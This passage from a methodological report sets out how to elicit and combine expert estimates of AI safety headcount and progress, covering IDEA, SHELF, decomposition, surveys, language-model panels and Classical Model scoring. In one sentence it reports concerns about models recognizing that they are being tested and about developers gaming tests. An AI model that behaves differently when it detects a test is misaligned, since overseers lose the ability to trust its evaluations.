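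IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified form of Delphi. The experts study the question and give a first estimate on their own. They then look at each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, but they don't have to agree. After that, each expert gives a second estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, share evidence and encourage critical thinking.

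SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, does aim for agreement. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe the steps:

1. The facilitator teaches the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities and gives them a practice problem.
2. The experts declare any vested interests and describe the evidence they are relying on.
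3. Each expert individually gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and the two quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles).
4. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves to the group.
5. The group discusses the differences and settles on one distribution. If the experts can't agree on what they believe, they describe what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion.
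6. The facilitator spells out what the distribution implies, such as a 10% chance that the headcount is above 200, and the group corrects anything that looks wrong.

Suppose two experts give very different headcounts for a company because only one of them counts refusal trainers. A Delphi summary would reveal this only if both had written down whom they counted, while in an IDEA or SHELF meeting the difference would probably come out within minutes. Now suppose they agree on the definition, but one has better contacts at the company. IDEA keeps their distributions separate, so a reader can see the disagreement. SHELF merges them into one, which helps if the group listens to the better-informed expert but does harm if it listens to the more persuasive one.

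### Does discussion make estimates better?

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with two mathematical ways of combining answers, equal weights and the Classical Model. Their experts were helping to plan a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease, and also answered questions whose answers the researchers already knew. All three methods beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best, but this was only one panel. SHELF also has people think about each question alone before they discuss it, so some of its advantage may come from having them consider it twice. Murray and colleagues cite a study by Hanea and colleagues that found that discussion within IDEA improves accuracy.

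The pilot study by Murray and colleagues provides an example of how discussion can mislead. In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model. Without a model, they were told to assume, the chance was 25%. For each of five hacking problems from a benchmark called Cybench, the experts imagined that it was the hardest problem the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the problem and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise. These are the estimates for the fourth problem, which was the second hardest:

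| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

During the discussion, the spread within group A shrank from 20 percentage points to 5, and group B reached complete agreement. But the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Group A had decided that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B had decided that the problems were tidy puzzles, unlike the messy work of developing real malware. With only five people, the pattern could be chance. Still, anyone who saw only one group might have taken its agreement as a sign that it was right.

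Discussion probably also prevented a mistake. On the easiest problem, one expert first estimated 75%, while everyone else's estimate was between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, that expert lowered the estimate to 30%. An analyst can get some of this benefit and limit the harm by running at least two separate groups and publishing the estimates from both before and after the discussion.

### Fifty estimates from each expert

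The researchers invited 20 people to the pilot. Eleven accepted and seven finished, but the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. Participants wanted to know how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the problem every time or had done it once. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new problem because the problems came in order of difficulty. A survey that asks for the size of the safety field in 2022, then 2023, then 2024 could easily produce apparent growth in the same way.

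Later in 2025, a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), built nine models of cyberattacks and used IDEA for one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The model has ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack. The researchers wanted each expert to estimate every factor at five levels of AI ability, which made about 50 estimates. Each estimate used the four-step question and came with a written rationale, so a full round required about 200 numbers and 50 explanations. The process had two rounds with an online workshop in between and took weeks or months. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

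Some answers look like the result of fatigue. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of their figure for attacks without it, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI ability. That expert may sincerely believe that better AI makes no difference to that factor, or may have been tempted to copy the previous answer after a few dozen similar questions.

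The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. A panel on AI safety capacity should expect the same problem when it estimates headcounts and budgets. If the panel is small, one extreme answer can distort the average. For example, if eight experts estimate a headcount of 50 and a ninth estimates 500, the average is 100, but the median is still 50.

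The nine were also a convenience sample of experts who were willing to take part. People who can spare weeks for a study may differ from the 34 who didn't participate. For AI safety, the missing experts might well be the staff of large AI companies, who know the most about the numbers that outsiders can't see. Wider ranges from the nine wouldn't fix this, because a range describes only the doubt of the expert who gave it.

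To avoid repeating the whole exercise for the other attack models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts. On the ransomware model, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Nobody knows which were closer to the truth, but the AI clearly wasn't a substitute for people on quantity questions, the type that matters most for headcounts.

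A panel on AI safety capacity would do better with a short list of questions. Each expert could answer a few about the organizations they know, plus three or four that everyone answers, so that the analyst can compare the experts. The questions also need to ask about a fixed date. If the number of technical safety researchers grows by about 26% a year, as the headcounts for 2022 and 2025 suggest, an expert who answers three months after another should give a figure about 6% higher, even if the two agree.

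### Breaking a total into parts

The ransomware study needed so many answers partly because it broke one risk into ten factors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain that AI could change how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, and that separate estimates capture each of these effects. An analyst could break up the safety headcount in a similar way:

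total FTEs = number of organizations × average staff × share of staff time spent on safety

Experiments suggest that decomposition helps with some quantities and not others. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalyzed two published studies and found that decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and very uncertain answers, but not on six others. In new experiments with 280 people and 1,078 estimates for 10 problems, decomposition again helped when the value was extreme and uncertain. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* gives "millions or more" as an example of a suitably large value. Worldwide spending on AI safety in dollars is easily that large, but a headcount of around a thousand probably isn't large enough, so the case for decomposing it is weaker.

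*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, reviews research on decomposition and lists several writers who think that multiplying a chain of probabilities reliably makes events look too unlikely. The evidence is also old. In the comments on another version, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, the author reports that a first skim found nothing worthwhile after 2006. A reader replied that sports betting strongly supports decomposition. That may be true, but bookmakers see match results every week and can correct each part of their models, while estimates of safety headcounts get almost no such feedback.

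Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. Suppose an expert's best estimates are 100 organizations, 30 staff per organization and a 40% share, which gives 1,200 FTEs. The expert's 90% range for each estimate runs from two-thirds to one and a half times its value. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90% range for the total is roughly 600 to 2,400. But an expert with a generous idea of what counts as safety may overestimate all three. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the range is about 360 to 4,050.

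Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the number of pairs of factors that might be correlated grows quickly, from 10 in a model with five factors to 45 in a model with ten. Most current models assume no correlations. Participants in their workshop of 22 experts doubted that more detail was worth having when data are scarce, because it can make a result look more accurate than it is.

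Another flaw in the formula for FTEs is that it can give the wrong total even when an expert answers all three questions perfectly. Suppose a field has two organizations, a nonprofit with 10 staff who all work on safety and a company with 1,000 staff who spend 2% of their time on it. The true total is 10 + 20 = 30 FTEs. The average number of staff is 505 and the average share is 51%, so the formula gives 2 × 505 × 0.51, or about 515 FTEs, which is about 17 times the true total.

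The analyst can avoid most of this by asking about nonprofits, universities and governments separately, and about each large AI company by name, and adding up the answers. That way, a mistake about one group affects only that part of the total. The analyst doesn't need to ask about groups whose team pages already give a good count. It also helps to ask for the total directly, before the parts. If an expert says 900 and their parts later add up to 2,000, the analyst should ask them why.

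### Making progress measurable

The question "How much progress did AI safety research make this year?" has no clear answer until somebody chooses a unit. One option is to ask for a ratio to a reference year, such as "If the field's research results in 2024 were worth 1, what were its results in 2026 worth?" Similarly, Murray and colleagues measure AI's help to attackers by dividing the chance of a successful attack with AI by the chance without it.

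Experts who are asked for a ratio to 2024 don't have to invent an absolute scale, but they may compare different things. One may think of the number of papers and another of the two or three results that mattered, and both have to remember 2024 accurately. The question also has to specify whether it is about how fast researchers work or how much their results are worth. A ratio also doesn't show how much work remains. The field could produce twice as much as in 2024 and still fall behind if the problem has become three times harder.

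The geometric mean is better than the ordinary average for combining experts' ratios, because the ordinary average can suggest opposite conclusions depending on which year is the reference. Suppose one expert says research in 2026 is 2 times as fast as in 2024, and another says it is 0.5 times as fast. These answers differ from no change by the same factor in opposite directions, so the natural middle is 1. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which suggests that research sped up. If the question had asked about 2024 relative to 2026, the same experts would have answered 0.5 and 2, and the average of 1.25 would have suggested that research slowed down. The geometric mean (here, the square root of 2 × 0.5) is 1 in both cases.

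Another option is to ask experts for the score on a fixed test. Researchers could plant 100 hidden faults in a model, and experts could estimate how many of them the best auditing method would find today. Someone can then run the test, so the question could also serve as a seed question. But the score doesn't measure dangers that the test doesn't cover. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also worried about tests becoming too easy, developers gaming them, and models recognizing that they are in a test. A test can quickly become too easy. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's problems in May 2024, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the following year, solved 55%.

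A score can also rise without any safety research if newer models are easier to audit. To isolate the contribution of research, someone could test the best methods from 2024 and from 2026 on the same model. That comparison wouldn't show whether the methods work on the newest models, which is what most people want to know.

A question about a milestone is simpler, such as "By 1 December 2026, had any team found all the planted faults in this model without being told where to look?" Experts can give a probability if the result isn't public yet. But a team that found 99 of the 100 faults counts the same as one that found none. Each version of the question misses something different, so an analyst should probably ask two versions and report the answers separately rather than merge them into one index of progress.

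### A headcount question, rewritten

"How many people at OpenAI are seriously working on AI safety these days?" is a bad question. The answers could be about as far apart as the published estimates for OpenAI given earlier, which were 15 and about 200.

*Key principles*, from OTexts' forecasting textbook, recommends clear and comprehensive definitions and warns against vague expressions and emotive terms. The word "seriously" in the question is vague, and it is also emotive because it invites the expert to judge the company. "People" could mean individuals or full-time equivalents, "these days" could mean this week or this year, and "AI safety" could include content moderation. The question also asks for a single number instead of a range.

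A better version would be:

> During November 2026, how many full-time equivalents did OpenAI devote to technical AI safety research?
>
> Count research on how to detect, understand or prevent dangerous behaviour by AI models, including serious misuse and loss of human control. Include employees and contractors in proportion to the working time they spend on this research, so a quarter of someone's time counts as 0.25. Leave out routine refusal training, content moderation, policy work and ordinary computer security. If a project improves both safety and capabilities, count it only if safety was the main reason for doing it.
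>
> 1. Give a number that you are 95% sure is too low.
> 2. Give a number that you are 95% sure is too high.
> 3. Give a number that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below.
> 4. What did you include, and which published estimates have you seen?

The first three items give the 5%, 95% and 50% quantiles directly, whereas the analyst would have to convert the answers to the four-step question. The fourth item can reveal a misreading before the analyst combines the answers, and it shows which experts may be repeating a published figure. The rule about projects with two purposes gives every expert the same standard, but it is still hard to apply from outside a company because few people know why the company chose a project.

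The analyst can test the wording by giving people the imaginary company's full staff details from the start. The right answer is then 55, and if several people give a different answer, the question needs to be reworded.

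## Surveys and panels of AI experts as sources of estimates

Once the headcount question is clear, the analyst has to decide who should answer it. No group knows the whole field of AI safety, and many of the people who know part of it have reasons to want a high or low number.

### Whom to ask

Company insiders know how their colleagues divide their time, though the head of one safety team may know little about another team. Insiders may overstate safety capacity to make the company look responsible, but a team leader who wants more staff has a reason to understate the team's size. The analyst therefore can't correct insiders' answers by subtracting a standard percentage.

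Funders read grant applications, which usually list staff, salaries and plans, sometimes for groups that don't have a website yet. They learn much less about safety teams at AI companies, because the companies pay for those teams themselves. A funder may also prefer to call the field neglected when asking donors for more money, and thriving when reporting on past grants.

Academics know their own specialty, including unpublished work. Academics who want their research to count as safety will tend to favour a broad definition. Most AI researchers aren't close to the safety field, however. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", according to its *FAQ*.

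Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. They usually have little stake in the answer and are used to expressing doubt as a probability. But they usually have no inside information about AI companies, so if ten of them estimate how many safety staff Google DeepMind has, they will mostly rely on the same public pages.

If each of the other groups estimates the part it can see, superforecasters could check whether the combined total is plausible and whether its range is wide enough.

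### The few questions about the present

Surveys of AI experts have asked many questions about the future but very few about the present. In 2023, AI Impacts, which runs the best-known survey, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. AI Impacts paid participants and kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. To keep the survey short, it sent most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. It also ran similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2024, but had not released the 2024 results when it published its FAQ.

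*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 survey results. Three of the questions concern the present or recent past. One asked whether progress in the respondent's own area of AI had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first. That may reflect a real acceleration, although people also remember recent work better.

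Another question asked respondents what fraction of the progress needed for human-level performance their area had made since they joined it. If a researcher joined 10 years ago and thinks the area has made a third of that progress since then, the remaining two-thirds would take 20 more years at the same pace. The median projection from these answers was 19 years. An analyst could ask safety researchers the same question about controlling very capable AI systems. But nobody knows how far away that goal is, so each answer would combine a judgment of what the field has achieved with a guess about how hard the rest will be.

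The third question, the closest to AI safety capacity, asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted it prioritized more, up from 49% in 2016. AI Impacts defined safety research but didn't ask respondents how much of it they thought was being done. A researcher who thinks safety gets 1% of AI research and should get 3% gives the same answer as one who thinks it gets 10% and should get 15%. Asking this would have produced more than a thousand estimates of the current amount of safety research.

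The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a larger continuing project called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks.

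This panel would be well suited to estimating present quantities, but the Forecasting Research Institute generally supplies those itself. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, the institute gave the panel an official estimate of 36 gigawatts for the capacity of very large data centres in 2024 and asked for forecasts for 2026, 2027 and 2030. Supplying the figure is sensible in a forecasting survey because it stops people from disagreeing over something they could look up, but it also means that the answers don't show how well the panel knows the present. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on a survey wave from May and June 2026, likewise covers future catastrophes, cybercrime losses and government restrictions.

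In the 2025 survey *Expert Survey*, 53 experts rated 105 areas of technical AI safety and security research for importance and tractability. The ratings don't measure how many people work in each area, but the list of areas could be useful for a headcount. If McAleese's 604 technical FTEs were spread evenly over the 105 areas, each would have fewer than six. A specialist could count that few people by name, which is much easier than guessing the size of the whole field. The analyst would have to avoid double-counting people who work in several areas.

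METR's survey of technical workers is an exception to the focus on the future, because it asks how much AI tools help them now.

### How framing changes expert answers

AI Impacts tested the effect of framing by randomly assigning respondents one of two versions of a question. Half received fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that AI would have reached a milestone by each one. The other half received fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. Someone with a settled belief should give the same distribution either way. But for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away when the years were fixed and 17 when the probabilities were fixed.

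Changing the milestone had an even larger effect. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that all tasks could be automated by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for all occupations until 2116, even though occupations are made of tasks. The researchers don't know why, but the occupations question first asked people about several jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

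By contrast, adding an example about biased AI systems to the definition of safety research made no difference to how much priority people wanted such research to have. That question offered five answers from "much less" to "much more", which may be too coarse to reveal a small effect. A headcount of safety researchers could still change considerably if the same example led people to include everyone who works on bias.

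An analyst can copy this design to estimate current capacity. Half the panel could give quantiles for the number of technical FTEs, and the other half could give the probabilities that it exceeds 500, 1,000 and 2,000. If the two halves imply very different medians, the analyst should widen the final range, because the answers depend at least partly on the question format.

METR's 2025 pilot on AI research acceleration, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how a question about the future can depend on an unstated estimate of the past. Eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. METR defined this as a two-year period before 2029 with as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in how well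 algorithms use it. Two participants who expected the same future growth could therefore give different answers if they disagreed about how much growth had already occurred. Participants' explanations also suggested that some understood the concepts differently.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the shared assumption removed most of the disagreement. Under the same assumption, the groups still disagreed widely about extreme events such as an unprecedented fall in world energy use, to which the experts gave median probabilities above 18% and the superforecasters below 0.5%. All of these medians are fragile because there were so few participants, but the technique is useful. An analyst could ask a panel to suppose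 that OpenAI has 200 safety staff and see whether their estimates for the whole field converge, which would show that most of the disagreement was about OpenAI.

Asking experts what other experts will think can also cause confusion. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after an error involving a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's view. Such questions let researchers score people by their agreement with other respondents when no true answer is available. But an expert who believes the field has 2,000 FTEs should still answer 1,100 if they expect everyone else to repeat that published figure.

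### Forecasts that look like estimates of the present

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months they made forecasts and wrote arguments to improve one another's predictions. One question was about the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts.

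In a post written with the institute, Hadshar lists these figures in a row headed "Current spending", next to a $60 million estimate from the research institute Epoch AI. According to the notes beside the row, Epoch's figure is for 2023 and the other two are forecasts for 2024. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so they were forecasting more than two years ahead. A reader who saw the row without its notes would think the experts had estimated current spending exactly.

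Adjusting for the date makes both forecasts look low. Epoch expected spending to grow by 34% to 91% a year, so $60 million in 2023 would become $80 million to $115 million in 2024. This comparison is still loose, because Epoch was estimating the largest "reasonable" training run. Also, only about two-thirds of the "experts" who answered specialized in AI or in existential risk generally.

The participants gave estimates of the present only in their written arguments. One team wrote that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another cited $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It is impossible to tell from the final forecasts how much of the error came from such figures. A forecaster who thinks that spending is $10 million and will grow three and a half times gives the same answer as one who thinks it is already $35 million and will stay there. Asking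 for the present figure first would have shown which of these a forecaster believed.

Giving survey respondents a current figure can skew their forecasts if the figure is out of date. In a 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of it was from August 2024. By the end of 2024, the total was about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. The same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline explains perhaps two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth.

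### The record of experts and superforecasters

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI performance, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
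| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts clearly did better on these four questions, but AI progressed faster than expected on all of them. Anyone who generally believed in rapid AI progress would have done well on every one, so they are closer to a single test than to four independent ones. Across all the scored questions, including those on energy and weapons, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

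More recent results don't show a stable advantage for the experts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The survey gave a baseline of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. This exceeded the baseline after 18 days and nearly reached both groups' medians with more than seven months left in the year.

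The panel's experts also underestimated progress on a test of hard programming problems. In late 2025 their median forecast for the best score in 2026 was 14%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so these scores correspond to about two and five correct solutions.

These results measure how well people predict change, not how well they know the present, so they don't justify giving either group more weight on present quantities. METR's pilot did include general-knowledge questions, whose answers already existed, but they had nothing to do with AI. Justifying a difference in weight by track record would require scoring both groups on current figures from the field, such as a compute share that a company is about to publish. Access to information can still justify unequal weights. A recent employee who has seen OpenAI's staff list should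 count for more on OpenAI's headcount than a superforecaster who hasn't, and perhaps for less on the number of academics in China.

The tournament results are a better reason to combine people's forecasts than to choose between groups. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median was more accurate than simply extrapolating past trends. An analyst with a reliable headcount from last year and a growth rate should therefore calculate the trend first, then ask experts what has changed since.

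### Language models as panel members

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, and says the next thing to learn is how far this carries over to other kinds of question. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, one of the tests behind Alexander's conclusion. But as Epoch AI explains, ForecastBench uses events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. It doesn't test whether a model can estimate a number that already exists in a company's private payroll records.

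In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) set up Delphi panels in which a language model played five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat-intelligence analyst. To check the panels against known answers, they took published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity tests, hid one rate at a time, and had a panel estimate it from the others. Panels run on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average success rate of the remaining agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

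Most of this skill depended on knowing which agent was which. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the tests, the models' estimates correlated negatively with the true values on two of the three tests. A model will presumably give better estimates for a well-known institute than for a team missing from its training data, the kind of team that existing headcounts miss. The models' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

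The panels also repeated the ransomware study from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given much lower quantities than the human experts. The panels' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but diverged for counts, such as the number of attackers. Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases in these counts from very capable AI than the human experts did, while GPT-5.1's estimates stayed close to the baseline. Because models can err in either direction, an analyst can't fix their counts with a standard correction.

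Another approach is to weight models by their answers to seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts the idea of the Classical Model but uses a different score. In the paper's standard version, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. For example, if one model gives probabilities of 90% and 40% to the correct answers on two seed questions, and another gives 90% and 10%, their geometric means are 60% and 30%, so the first model gets twice the weight. Zheng and Zhang calculated separate weights for each subject because a model can be good at biology and poor at economics.

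The researchers tested seed-question weighting on multiple-choice exams. With seven models of mixed quality, the weighted panel answered 87.8% of the harder exam's questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for equal weights. The best single model scored 88.0%, so weighting mainly kept the weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy. With three leading models, weighting added 2 percentage points on the harder exam and only 0.2 on the easier one. Weighting helped much more when the researchers added five artificial experts that were confidently wrong about economics to a panel of three real models. Accuracy on economics was then 67% with equal weights and 89% with seed-question weights.

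This is good evidence for using seed questions when some panel members may be unreliable. Seed questions would be harder to use for AI safety capacity, because weighting worked better with 50 per subject than with five, and the field publishes few suitable figures. The figures would also have to be newer than the models' training data, and the models couldn't be allowed to search for them. Otherwise a model might score well only because it had read the answer.

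### Whether several models are several witnesses

Most language models were trained on many of the same public pages. If those pages include McAleese's analysis, five models that estimate about 1,100 FTEs may all be repeating that one source.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a larger panel. If *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

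*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between models is 0.5, five models provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and 274 provide about as much as two. Nobody has measured this correlation for estimates of safety headcounts, but it is probably high if every model relies on the same two or three published counts.

Giving one model several personalities adds even less. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panels exchanged arguments, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. The near-perfect agreement in the final answers of one model's five "specialists" therefore means very little. Models that give different answers aren't necessarily independent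 either, because they can still share a large error.

Adding more bots can make a forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that a team of the ten best forecasting bots was statistically level with ten professional human forecasters, at −0.26 points per question. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, evidently because the weaker bots added more error than information.

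A model can still add information if it reads more of the public record than a person has time for, or if the analyst gives it documents it hasn't seen, such as notes from interviews with former employees. In the second case the new evidence comes from the employees, so running the notes from one interview through five models still provides only one interview's worth of new evidence. The analyst can check which documents an estimate depends on by removing one at a time and asking again, though this can't remove what the model learned in training.

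Models may be most useful for testing questions before human experts answer them. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. Respondents were meant to start from $550,000, but four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human medians. An analyst could test a headcount question in the same way, and find out whether it is clear if "safety staff" includes refusal trainers before nine experts answer it.

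## Scoring and weighting experts with seed questions

After nine experts have answered a headcount question, the analyst must decide how much to trust each expert's distribution. Roger Cooke's Classical Model uses seed questions to score each expert on calibration and informativeness. The product of the two scores becomes the expert's weight in a linear pool. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the full derivation.

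### From ranges to a p-value

Suppose another pair of experts, A and B, answer ten seed questions about the AI safety field. For each question, each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true answer should fall in the lowest and highest bins 5% of the time each, and in the two middle bins 45% of the time each.

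When the true answers arrive, the analyst counts how many fell into each bin. A's ten truths fall 0, 5, 4 and 1. B's fall 3, 3, 1 and 3, which means that B's 90% ranges missed six times out of ten. The Classical Model measures how far such counts are from the expected ones with the statistic

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

Here *N* is the number of seeds, *s* is the share of true values that fall in a bin, *p* is the share the expert's probabilities imply, and Σ is the sum over the four bins. An empty bin adds zero to the sum.

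| Bin | *p* | A's truths | A's *s* ln(*s* ÷ *p*) | B's truths | B's *s* ln(*s* ÷ *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5375 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 5 | 0.0527 | 3 | −0.1216 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.0471 | 1 | −0.1504 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0693 | 3 | 0.5375 |
| Sum | 1 | 10 | 0.0749 | 10 | 0.8030 |
| *T* (20 × the sum) | | | 1.5 | | 16.1 |
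| Statistical accuracy | | | 0.68 | | 0.001 |

The formula compares the expert's stated probabilities with the observed shares, which are the probabilities that fit the counts best. The observed shares make the counts about twice as likely as A's probabilities do, and about 3,000 times as likely as B's do. *T* is twice the natural logarithm of this ratio.

The bottom row of the table gives each expert's statistical accuracy, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least as large. If an expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, *T* roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (not four, because the shares have to add up to 1). Statistical accuracy is 0.68 for A and 0.0011 for B, so a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as B about once in 900 attempts.

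The Classical Model uses the p-value of an ordinary significance test as a grade for each expert's calibration. Cooke says explicitly that a low score doesn't mean the analyst has "rejected" the expert.

The score is coarse. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) shows that nobody can score above 0.83 with ten seeds, because a perfect match would need half a truth in each outer bin. It also compares two hypothetical experts with identical ranges that contain eight of the ten truths. One expert's truths fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the bins, for a score of 0.83. The other has more accurate medians, four of which match the truth exactly, but the counting rule places those truths in the bin below the median. The counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score drops to 0.39. With so few seeds, the chi-square curve also fits the real distribution of *T* poorly. The difference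 between 0.83 and 0.39 may not be meaningful, although the difference between 0.68 and 0.001 still is.

### The information score

The Classical Model's other score measures how concentrated each distribution is. The analyst first needs a plausible range for every question. It runs from the lowest quantile that any expert gave to the highest, including the truth if the question is a seed, with an extra 10% added at each end. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin and calculates

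information = Σ *p* ln(*p* ÷ *r*)

where *r* is the share of the plausible range that the bin covers. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero.

Suppose A and B also estimate the safety headcount of the imaginary company, whose true figure is 55 FTEs. A's quantiles are 40, 60 and 100, and B's are 110, 120 and 140. The plausible range extends 10 FTEs past the lowest and highest quantiles, so it runs from 30 to 150 and is 120 FTEs wide. A's four bins are 10, 20, 40 and 50 FTEs wide, which gives an information score of 0.45. B's are 80, 10, 20 and 10 FTEs wide, which gives 1.05. B scores higher because B puts 90% of the probability in a quarter of the range.

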